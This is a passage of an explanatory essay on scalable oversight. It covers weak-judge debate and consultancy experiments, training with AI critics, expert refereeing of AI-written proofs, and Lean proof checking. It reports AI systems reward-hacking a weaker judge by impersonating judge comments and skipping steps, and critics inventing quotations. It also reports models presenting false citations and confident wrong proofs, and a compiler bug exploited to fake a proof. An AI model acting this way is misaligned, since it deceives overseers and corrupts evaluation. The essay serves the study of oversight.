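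A researcher who had run debate experiments replied to Roger that the even split was deliberate. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by always agreeing with it, which makes it hard to see what the supervision added. The researcher added that debaters can also be trained to choose their answers. Another commenter doubted that the truth is easier to defend before a non-expert. Someone can write plausible arguments both that √3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a judge who reads only one may well accept it.

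To study open consultancy, Kenton and colleagues selected the consultancies in which the model was defending the answer it would have chosen on its own. On text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, that answer was right 84% of the time. Judges were as likely to accept it when it was wrong as when it was right, so their acceptance had a likelihood ratio of about 1. An accepted answer was still about 84% likely to be right, which anyone could have known from the consultant's record without reading the argument. When an opponent attacked the answer, judges rejected wrong answers much more often and right ones a little more often.

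Judges also accepted wrong answers more often when the consultant had chosen them than when the researchers had assigned them. Kenton and colleagues think this is because a capable model's own mistakes are mostly on harder questions, whereas random assignment also makes it defend wrong answers to easy ones. Assigning answers may therefore make consultants look less reliable than they are. A judge who measured her detection rate on assigned wrong answers would also probably overestimate how many of a model's own mistakes she would notice.

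None of this tests Roger's main claim, because nobody had trained these consultants to be convincing.

### Five pairs of models

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal, compares open consultancy with a debate in which the critic is also free to choose its side. A proposer writes a solution and defends it, a critic says whether it agrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is right. All three see the whole problem. The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. They checked the programs against hidden tests and the puzzle answers against the correct grids.

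They tried five pairings of a weaker judge with a stronger model that served as both proposer and critic. The critic helped in three of them. In those three, the wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points as a share of all solutions. The false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted, fell by more. The table gives approximate rates calculated from the paper's error counts, and the last column shows how far the judge's acceptance should move someone who starts at even odds.

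| Proposer and critic, then judge | Task | False acceptance rate, without and with critic | Belief after acceptance, without and with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 49% → 22% | 67% → 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 70% → 47% | 58% → 68% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 61% → 33% | 61% → 74% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 42% → 42% | 69% → 70% |
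| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 38% → 43% | 69% → 67% |

The puzzle results are based on few errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 45 puzzles wrong, and the judge accepted 22 of those solutions without the critic and 10 with it. In the three pairings where the critic helped, judges rejected correct solutions no more often than they did without it.

Elasky and colleagues also tested whether any second model would have done as well. For two of the programming pairings, they gave the judge a second consultant that presented its own solution and defended it. This made no clear difference to the stronger judge and made the weaker one worse.

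### What the judge does with a critique

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a critic to help. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says.

In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge accepted about 64% of the wrong solutions when it saw only the solution, while the critic approved about 27% of them, so the judge could catch many more errors by following the critic. The gpt-oss judge accepted about 40% of the wrong solutions on its own, but its critic approved 53%, so following the critic would have made the judge miss more errors. In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage alone isn't enough to make a critic helpful.

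A programming problem about trees shows how a critique can help. The program had to build a tree with n nodes in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program rejected a request only if the total was below n. Without a critic, the judge traced the examples printed in the problem and one trivial case, and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge worked it out for itself and tried three nodes with a total of 3, which neither debater had tested. The judge rejected the program because no tree with three nodes has a total below 5.

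In another problem, the gpt-oss critic found a real bug. For an input of 0, the program printed 4 instead of 1, though the critic wrongly said it printed 0. The judge wrote a table showing the right output, based on a special rule for 0 that the program didn't have, instead of tracing the few lines of code. The judge called the critic mistaken and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

The researchers had Claude Opus review samples of the transcripts to see how common such behaviour was. When judges in the three successful pairings reached a correct verdict, they had done their own checking at least 88% of the time, in both full consultancies and full debates. The gpt-oss judge had done so 82% of the time in consultancies but only 31% of the time in debates. For the small Qwen judge, the figures were 67% and 53%. A critic can therefore make a judge check less, perhaps because the judge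 relies on the critic's checking instead. No person verified these reviews, but a few misread transcripts could not explain a drop as large as the one for gpt-oss.

The two conditions are still a hypothesis, as Elasky and colleagues say, because the experiment included only five pairings. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment doesn't show whether a critic would help if only one of them held.

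The critic also helped more when the judge did worse alone. The score used to compare methods gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In the larger Qwen pairing, the critic raised this score by 14 points. Simplifying the judge's instructions reduced the gain to 7.3 points, and replacing the judge with the 122B model under the original instructions reduced it to 3.3. With both changes, the gain was 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. The gain shrank because the judge's score without a critic rose, while its score with a critic hardly changed.

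The original instructions required the judge to build its own counterexample before calling a solution wrong, and sometimes it made up a false one. In one case the proposer and the critic were both right that a program worked, but the judge rejected it over a bug that the preceding line of code prevented. Looking harder for errors can thus raise the chance of faulting a sound argument as well as of catching a bad one.

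Argument beyond the critic's first statement added almost nothing. In the successful pairings, judges that read only that statement agreed 94% to 99% of the time with judges that read the full debate. The 2024 comparison also found no significant difference between one round and three. For someone in the woman's position, this suggests asking a second capable model to check the derivation once, then testing any specific objection it raises.

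All of these rates depend on a reliable answer key. In an earlier experiment with BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, Elasky and Nakasako found that judges seemed to accept 90% of the wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. They traced the difference to faulty tasks and tests. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including both ends, so 1 to 10 January should give ten entries, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten and the judge accepted them, but the verdict was scored as a mistake. A later review found at least one flaw in 57% of the 1,140 tasks. Measuring a judge's detection rate on the original tasks would therefore have meant counting some correct verdicts as missed errors.

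### Opponents that can change their minds

The critic in those debates could agree with the proposer at the start but could not change its position later. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let two models settle their disagreement in rounds. The models begin with different answers, one of which is right. In each round, each model reads the other's argument, looks for the crux (the specific premise or step on which they differ), and then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree. If they never agree, the judge decides after they have narrowed down the disputed point.

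On expert-level science and general knowledge questions, weaker judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% of the time with ordinary debate, which is no better than guessing between the two answers.

The improvement doesn't mean that the judges became better at finding errors. Jiang and colleagues assume that the judge will almost always accept an answer the two models agree on, so its accuracy in those cases depends mainly on whether the models converge on the truth. The models may also converge on a wrong answer, called an agreement trap, and a weak judge can't easily tell this from agreement on the right one. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models follow their instructions and are not trying to deceive anyone. A judge that relies on the models' agreement therefore needs evidence about how often such agreements are right, just as it would need a track record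 for a single consultant.

### What a model learns from a weaker judge

In all of these experiments, the models argued as instructed and were not trained on the judge's verdicts. Such training changes how a model argues, and an experiment on mathematics problems published in 2026 by Kenton and colleagues shows one possible result.

The researchers used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which is RLHF with a language model in place of the human raters. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The solver was a version of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash that started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share that were favourable. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

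Without a critic, the solver's accuracy on problems held back from training rose to 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. It had learned to win the judge's approval for wrong solutions, a case of reward hacking. It used authoritative language, skipped steps, and sometimes declared that the problem itself was flawed. It also inserted comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. These comments were in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. During training, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

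The researchers then trained the same model to play both solver and critic, rewarding the critic with whatever share of the verdicts the solver lost. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver did not learn to impersonate anyone. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A solver rewarded for matching the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered a little under half of the difference. The gain of two points is modest, but Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy did not fall afterwards, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

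In preliminary runs, using critics that did not keep training alongside the solver was no better than having no critic. Asking the solver to set out its work in short numbered steps did not help either. Its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, so a tidy layout like that of the woman's 40-step derivation does not by itself protect against a wrong conclusion.

### Why the critics needed a word limit

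The gains came only with the limit of 150 words per critique described earlier. Without it, critics won almost every problem by writing at length. A critic earned a reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one. Once the solver was right about 70% of the time, the critic could gain on most problems only by getting correct solutions rejected, which was easy because the judge tended to favor long answers. Training gives the solver little incentive to solve a problem correctly if it will lose anyway.

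Kenton and colleagues think that this kind of exploitation is the normal result of training with debate unless designers restrict the players. But a restriction that protects the judge from bad objections may also keep her from understanding a good one, because a subtle error can take more than 150 words to explain.

The word limit did not make the critics honest. Some of their objections were sound, such as those pointing out steps the solver had skipped, but others were quibbles about the problem's wording, such as whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex. Early in training the critics often conceded that a solution was right. Because the reward penalised concessions, by the end they rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. The judge therefore lost most of the evidence that concessions would have provided.

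Critics behaved worse when the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting the verdict to fewer than 50 words. They invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made this judge's verdicts more accurate, but it did not help the ordinary judge. Elasky and colleagues' weakest judges gained nothing from rebuttals, perhaps because the critics in that study had not been trained to win and made fewer false claims for a rebuttal to expose.

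Kenton and colleagues report that in the similar experiment by Wells and others (2026), where critics won with spurious criticisms, the solver became more accurate but reward hacking got worse as training went on. Wells and others used easier problems, most of which the starting model could already solve and check, so they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. Kenton and colleagues consider this limit an artificial handicap. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered, but in both, critics gained by misleading the judge about correct solutions.

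A critic that can identify correct solutions may also fail to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train one critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this accurately. They rewarded another critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, but it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too erratic.

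The judge's task was also harder than finding a flaw, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right. When a critic exposed a bad step, the answer could still be correct, and the judge might have to solve the problem itself to find out. In a pilot with mathematics problems, Elasky and colleagues saw a critic accept the crucial step of a solution without checking it. The answer key would have counted this as a success because the final number was right.

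### Measuring the detection rate again

A detection rate measured before training may be badly wrong afterwards. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and a judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. An answer she accepts then has an 82% chance of being right. If training the model on her verdicts raises those acceptance rates to 95% and 80%, and half the answers are still right, that chance falls to 54%. She may read as carefully as before and still find nothing wrong with most of the answers.

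These numbers are invented, but the people who judged programs for Wen and colleagues also caught fewer errors after the model's training than before. The danger resembles that of the author who submits whichever of 20 drafts passes the judge's check, except that the author has to start again with each new claim. Training makes the model more likely to write in whatever way has passed before, so it can mislead the judge on its first attempt at a problem new to both.

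Iyengar's advice to measure a checker again whenever the author changes therefore applies to a model that has had more training, even if it keeps the same name. The new test needs problems with known answers that were not used in the training. Where no such problems exist, a rising approval rate is no substitute, since approval rose while accuracy fell in the 2026 experiment. A critic that trains with the solver can slow the decline in accuracy, but the judge would still have to measure how often the critic now leads her to reject correct answers.

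## Expert readers and proof checkers: AI-written mathematics

Mathematicians who referee AI-written proofs are much better at finding errors than most of the judges described so far. They often learn later whether they were right, because someone finds a gap or counterexample, or writes a version of the proof that a computer can check.

### First Proof

In February 2026, 11 mathematicians set a test called First Proof. They took ten lemmas (minor theorems that help to prove larger ones) from their own unreleased papers and invited anyone to prove them with AI within a week. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that in the organisers' own tests, AI models produced confident proofs of all ten lemmas, but only two were correct. The models wrote as confidently when they were wrong as when they were right, so their confidence was no evidence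 that a proof was correct (a likelihood ratio of 1).

OpenAI spent the week running an unreleased model with advice from mathematicians. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he and his colleagues thought six of its ten solutions were probably correct. Reviewers then judged one of the six wrong, and Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI still counted at least five as likely correct. Five out of six is much better than the public models' two out of ten, but OpenAI's model was also stronger, so the comparison doesn't show how much the experts' reading contributed.

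Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes the mistakes that made checking so hard. The models overstated known results when citing them, or made mistakes deep inside tedious calculations. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said some were errors that no human who understood the vocabulary would make. A referee who assumes that the author understands the vocabulary may not think to look for such errors.

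Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report on a stricter second round in *First Proof Second Batch*. They ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems and recruited 30 mathematicians to referee the answers. One system failed to answer one problem, which left 39 solutions. Two or three specialists read each solution without knowing which system had written it. Most of this took place over two days at Harvard, although refereeing a typical proof takes half a year or more, according to Howlett (2026) in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*.

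A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Referees considered a mathematical gap minor if they would trust another specialist to fix it without anyone checking the fix.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
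| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| All | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 |

Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, or 44%, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. (Momus's developers say that technical faults spoiled part of its run.)

In at least five of the 19 rejected solutions, the AI admitted that its solution was incomplete. In others, a false citation hid the gap. For the fourth problem, ChatGPT quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to a paper by the mathematician who had set the problem. The paper contains no such theorem, and all three referees noticed this. For the fifth problem, ChatGPT claimed a complete proof, but at the decisive point it cited a result as true everywhere when the result is true only "almost everywhere", a technical term that allows exceptions. Abouzaid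 and colleagues remark that a non-expert would have trouble isolating this error.

The referees often found that the AI solutions explained routine steps in great detail but treated the hardest ones briefly, citing "standard arguments" or a paper that didn't contain the result. Random spot-checks work badly on such a proof because almost every step checked will be sound. The pattern should also worry the woman with the 40 steps, because the 12 she couldn't check either use a theorem she doesn't know or skip some algebra, and these solutions tended to fail in such places.

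The referees had an advantage that readers of new results lack, because each problem's author had already solved it. In their reports, the referees compared the AI solutions with the author's. Two of the AI solutions were attempted proofs of the opposite of the right answer, which is easy to notice for someone who knows the answer.

Even so, a pass means only that two or three experts found no serious error. The test can't measure how often such a panel misses a serious error, because it used the panel's verdict as the standard of correctness. Errors do remain in specialists' own proofs, as one did in the prover-estimator theorem until 2026.

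Experts are scarce, which makes models appealing as referees. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, compared models' grades with those of 48 experts, who spent over 1,000 hours grading more than 1,300 AI-written proofs at university level. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, while Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, passed 90.2%. Llama must therefore have passed at least about 70% of the proofs that the experts failed. Claude Opus 4.5 and two other models were also too generous, but by smaller margins. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better referees.

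### Proofs without the usual warning signs

Mathematicians don't always check every line of a proof. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, describe how experienced readers form an impression of a proof, which they call its smell, before checking its steps. A proof smells good if it explains why the result is true, which parts are new and where the difficulty lies. Relying on smell has worked reasonably well until now, because authors with good intuition mostly write proofs whose errors they can fix, while authors without it tend to make superficial mistakes that make readers suspicious.

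The method depends on a link between how a proof reads and whether it is right. Klowden and Tao argue that AI weakens this link, because developers design models to produce text that looks as much as possible like a correct proof. The text can look flawless yet rest on a blunder, such as the claim that all odd numbers are prime. They also expect that models trained only to pass formal checks could write "odorless" proofs, which are correct and look well written but give little insight.

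The First Proof reports are evidence that clear writing and correctness are more weakly linked in AI-written proofs. One rejected solution to the eighth problem was easy to read but lacked its most crucial step. The referees of the seventh problem agreed that one solution was too badly written to publish, although its argument was correct.

AI proofs still have their own warning signs, such as a vague paragraph at the hardest step or a citation that doesn't support the claim. Referees can learn to look for these. But if developers train models on the referees' verdicts, the models may learn to avoid the signs without filling the gaps in the proofs.

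### The October manuscripts

Klowden and Tao also say that a proof with a clear strategy is easier to repair, even though a single misplaced sign can invalidate a long argument. The sign error in OpenAI's October 2026 release was evidently not easy to repair, since the company says it withdraws a paper only if it can't fix it. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026) reports in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* that some of OpenAI's revisions to 14 other manuscripts patched proofs, but others corrected a statement, clarified assumptions or replaced an outdated citation.

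Five weeks after the release, still three manuscripts had been withdrawn, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics. That would be good evidence for the other 719 if specialists had read them all, but at a week per manuscript, reading them would take one specialist nearly 14 years. Some may remain only because nobody has read them closely.

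About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, and none of the three withdrawn ones did. This is weaker evidence for Lean than it seems, because the same error led to all three withdrawals, so they amount to one case, and about 55% of all the manuscripts had no Lean code. The way Lean checks a proof is a better reason to trust it.

### What a proof checker does

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes too many steps to be practical by hand, so mathematicians use software. A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even shows how the checking works. A number is even if it equals k + k for some whole number k.

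1. The author writes the theorem in Lean's language: if a and b are even, then a + b is even. Lean displays this as the goal.
2. The author uses the definition to write a as r + r and b as s + s.
3. The goal is now to find a k for which a + b equals k + k. The author proposes r + s.
4. The goal becomes (r + r) + (s + s) = (r + s) + (r + s). The author cites rules for rearranging sums, which other people have already proved and stored in Lean's library.
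5. Lean displays "No goals", because nothing remains to prove.
6. A small program called the kernel checks the finished proof, with every detail filled in, against the axioms and the rules of logic.

*The Shape of Math To Come* (Kontorovich, 2025) explains that Lean either accepts each line or reports an error. If the author had proposed r instead of r + s in step 3, the remaining goal would have been (r + r) + (s + s) = r + r, and no rule would have proved it.

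Lean can't skip a hard step the way a human reader can. If the woman's derivation were written in Lean, each of the 12 steps she couldn't follow would need a complete justification, and citing "standard arguments" would not be enough. A successful check therefore shows that every step follows, which is much more than a reader shows by finding no errors.

In *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks proofs from untrusted sources. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why. If the kernel works correctly, it detects 100% of invalid steps, so the author who writes 20 drafts of a proof of a false statement won't get any of them accepted. Training a model on Lean's verdicts can't teach it to get an invalid step accepted either, unless it finds a bug in the kernel.

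Length also stops being a problem when a proof is formally checked, because small doubts about many steps no longer add up. Kontorovich imagines an AI that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct. He would not rely on it, because he would have to read all 100 to find the bad one and might still miss it. He would prefer ten papers a year with formal proofs.

Kontorovich goes too far when he says that any error rate above zero makes such a tool unusable. Someone who needs only one of the theorems, and accepts being 99% sure of it, could use it without reading the proof. Errors become a problem when mathematicians build on one another's results, because a theorem that depends on many such results is much less certain than any one of them.

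The main drawback of formal proofs has been the labour of writing them. In September 2025 Kontorovich could not even state in Lean most of the theorems that interested him. In March 2026 Klowden and Tao estimated that formalising a proof took five to ten times as long as writing it. By November, *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gave instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers. Many sound theorems still have no Lean proof, so the lack of one is little evidence against a result.

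### What people still have to check

An author can write the word "sorry" in place of a proof, and the proof checker Lean will treat the goal as finished. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) uses it to "prove" that 2 = 2, and it would work for any other goal. Mathematicians use "sorry" to mark gaps they mean to fill later. Lean can list every assumption a proof depends on, including any remaining "sorry".

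The same list of assumptions also exposes cleverer tricks. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that the security firm found in how Lean handled text. If a program asked for one character from a position far beyond the end of a text, Lean's logic gave an empty result, but its compiled code returned the whole text. Together these implied that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. Lean displayed check marks beside a tiny proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, although Anthropic's genuine formal proof runs to 13 million lines. The kernel was not at fault, and the list showed an extra assumption, that Lean's compiler could be trusted. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days.

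Kernels can have bugs too. Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding them in 2026, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing the proof it was asked for. Breitner has never seen an agent do this unprompted. The standard precaution is to run the proof through several checkers by different programmers, in the hope that they don't share a bug. Breitner also wrote a checker that is itself formally verified. An AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, appeared in November 2026, and mathematicians used this checker to test it.

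No proof checker can make sure that a formal statement means what people think it means. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in natural numbers when n is greater than 2. Klowden and Tao point out that this assumes the natural numbers start at 1. If an AI starts them at 0, it can give a valid formal proof that the theorem is false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³.

Readers of OpenAI's collection can be misled in a similar way. Xena, quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who saw that the manuscript came with Lean code and didn't look further would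 have been wrong about what Lean had checked.

So people still have to read the formal statement and any new definitions it uses, and look for mistakes. They are relying on the no-flaw rule again, but for a much shorter text. They can also test a definition on simple cases, such as zero. Xena recommends running tests on any AI-written Lean code before trusting it, and reported in November that nobody had yet done so systematically for the OpenAI collection.

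### A flawed step in economics

Most fields that use mathematics don't require formal proofs, and their published arguments rest on referees' approval. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, Toda (2026) asked several AI models to check four published economics papers, each of which contained an error that Toda had helped to identify or correct.

One was a 1985 paper on asset bubbles by Jean Tirole, who later won a Nobel prize. It has more than 2,000 citations, but 40 years passed before anyone published a correction to a false proposition in it. At the faulty step, Tirole infers that the interest rate must settle at a particular level because another quantity shrinks to zero. He overlooks the possibility that the interest rate grows without limit while the economy's capital disappears.

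When Toda asked whether the proof was correct, Gemini and Claude answered that it was. Refine, a paid service for checking papers, raised only minor points. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro pointed out several gaps but still called the result and its core logic correct. Toda then asked about the doubtful step. Gemini produced one plausible defence after another and stopped defending the step only when he uploaded the published correction. ChatGPT had not singled out the step unprompted, but after a single question it agreed that the step was unjustified, and several prompts later it produced a counterexample with a complete proof.

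Toda concludes that no model located a true error without substantial human guidance, but his results for the other three papers are better than that. ChatGPT identified the problem in each paper from his first prompt, although one prompt pointed directly to the problem. In a 1992 paper, for example, the proof assumed that a sequence that never settles down must keep making jumps of at least some fixed size. The sequence sin(√t) is a counterexample because it keeps swinging between −1 and 1 in smaller and smaller steps. ChatGPT gave a similar counterexample and then a correct proof of the theorem, which was true despite the faulty proof. Gemini had called the original proof sound. However, corrections to these three papers were public by 2025, so ChatGPT may have seen them in training. For the Tirole test, Toda had switched off web search and memory, and the correction had appeared in a journal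 only that month.

All four papers contained errors, so the test doesn't show how often the models would fault a sound proof. Toda also didn't challenge any correct steps to see whether the models would abandon them. A model that simply agreed with his suspicions would have appeared to do well once he began questioning it.

Toda also shows that the approval of human referees can mean little. Ten reviewers and advisers assessed one of the four papers for various journals, and as far as he can tell, none of them read the proof. If nobody looked for errors, the lack of reported errors is no evidence for the theorem.

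### Work that no program can check

Economists could in principle put the mathematics of all four papers into Lean to check what follows from their definitions. That would not settle the argument over one of them, because people would still have to decide which definition of a bubble it ought to use. In that 2018 paper, Miao and Wang's model splits a company's stock price into two parts, one of which they call a bubble. Toda and a coauthor replied that it isn't a bubble by the standard definition. Miao and Wang defended their paper, and some referees dismissed the issue as semantic.

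Some AI safety research is also like this. Developers hope AI models will do much of this research, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* treats the difficulty of evaluating the models' work as a central obstacle. Carlsmith is more hopeful about empirical work, where researchers can run experiments and test predictions. Conceptual work is harder to evaluate. For example, someone might argue that a training method will remain safe for models far more capable than today's. No experiment on current models can settle this directly, and people who have thought about such questions for years still disagree.

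Carlsmith suggests that evaluators look at how an AI produced its work as well as the work itself. For instance, they might study whether the model tends to deceive people on tasks where they can catch it. He also hopes that AI models can first speed up the empirical research, which might give people better ways to oversee models that do the conceptual research. Until then, someone who finds nothing wrong with an AI's conceptual argument can't compare it with a known solution, as the First Proof referees could, or run it through a proof checker's kernel.
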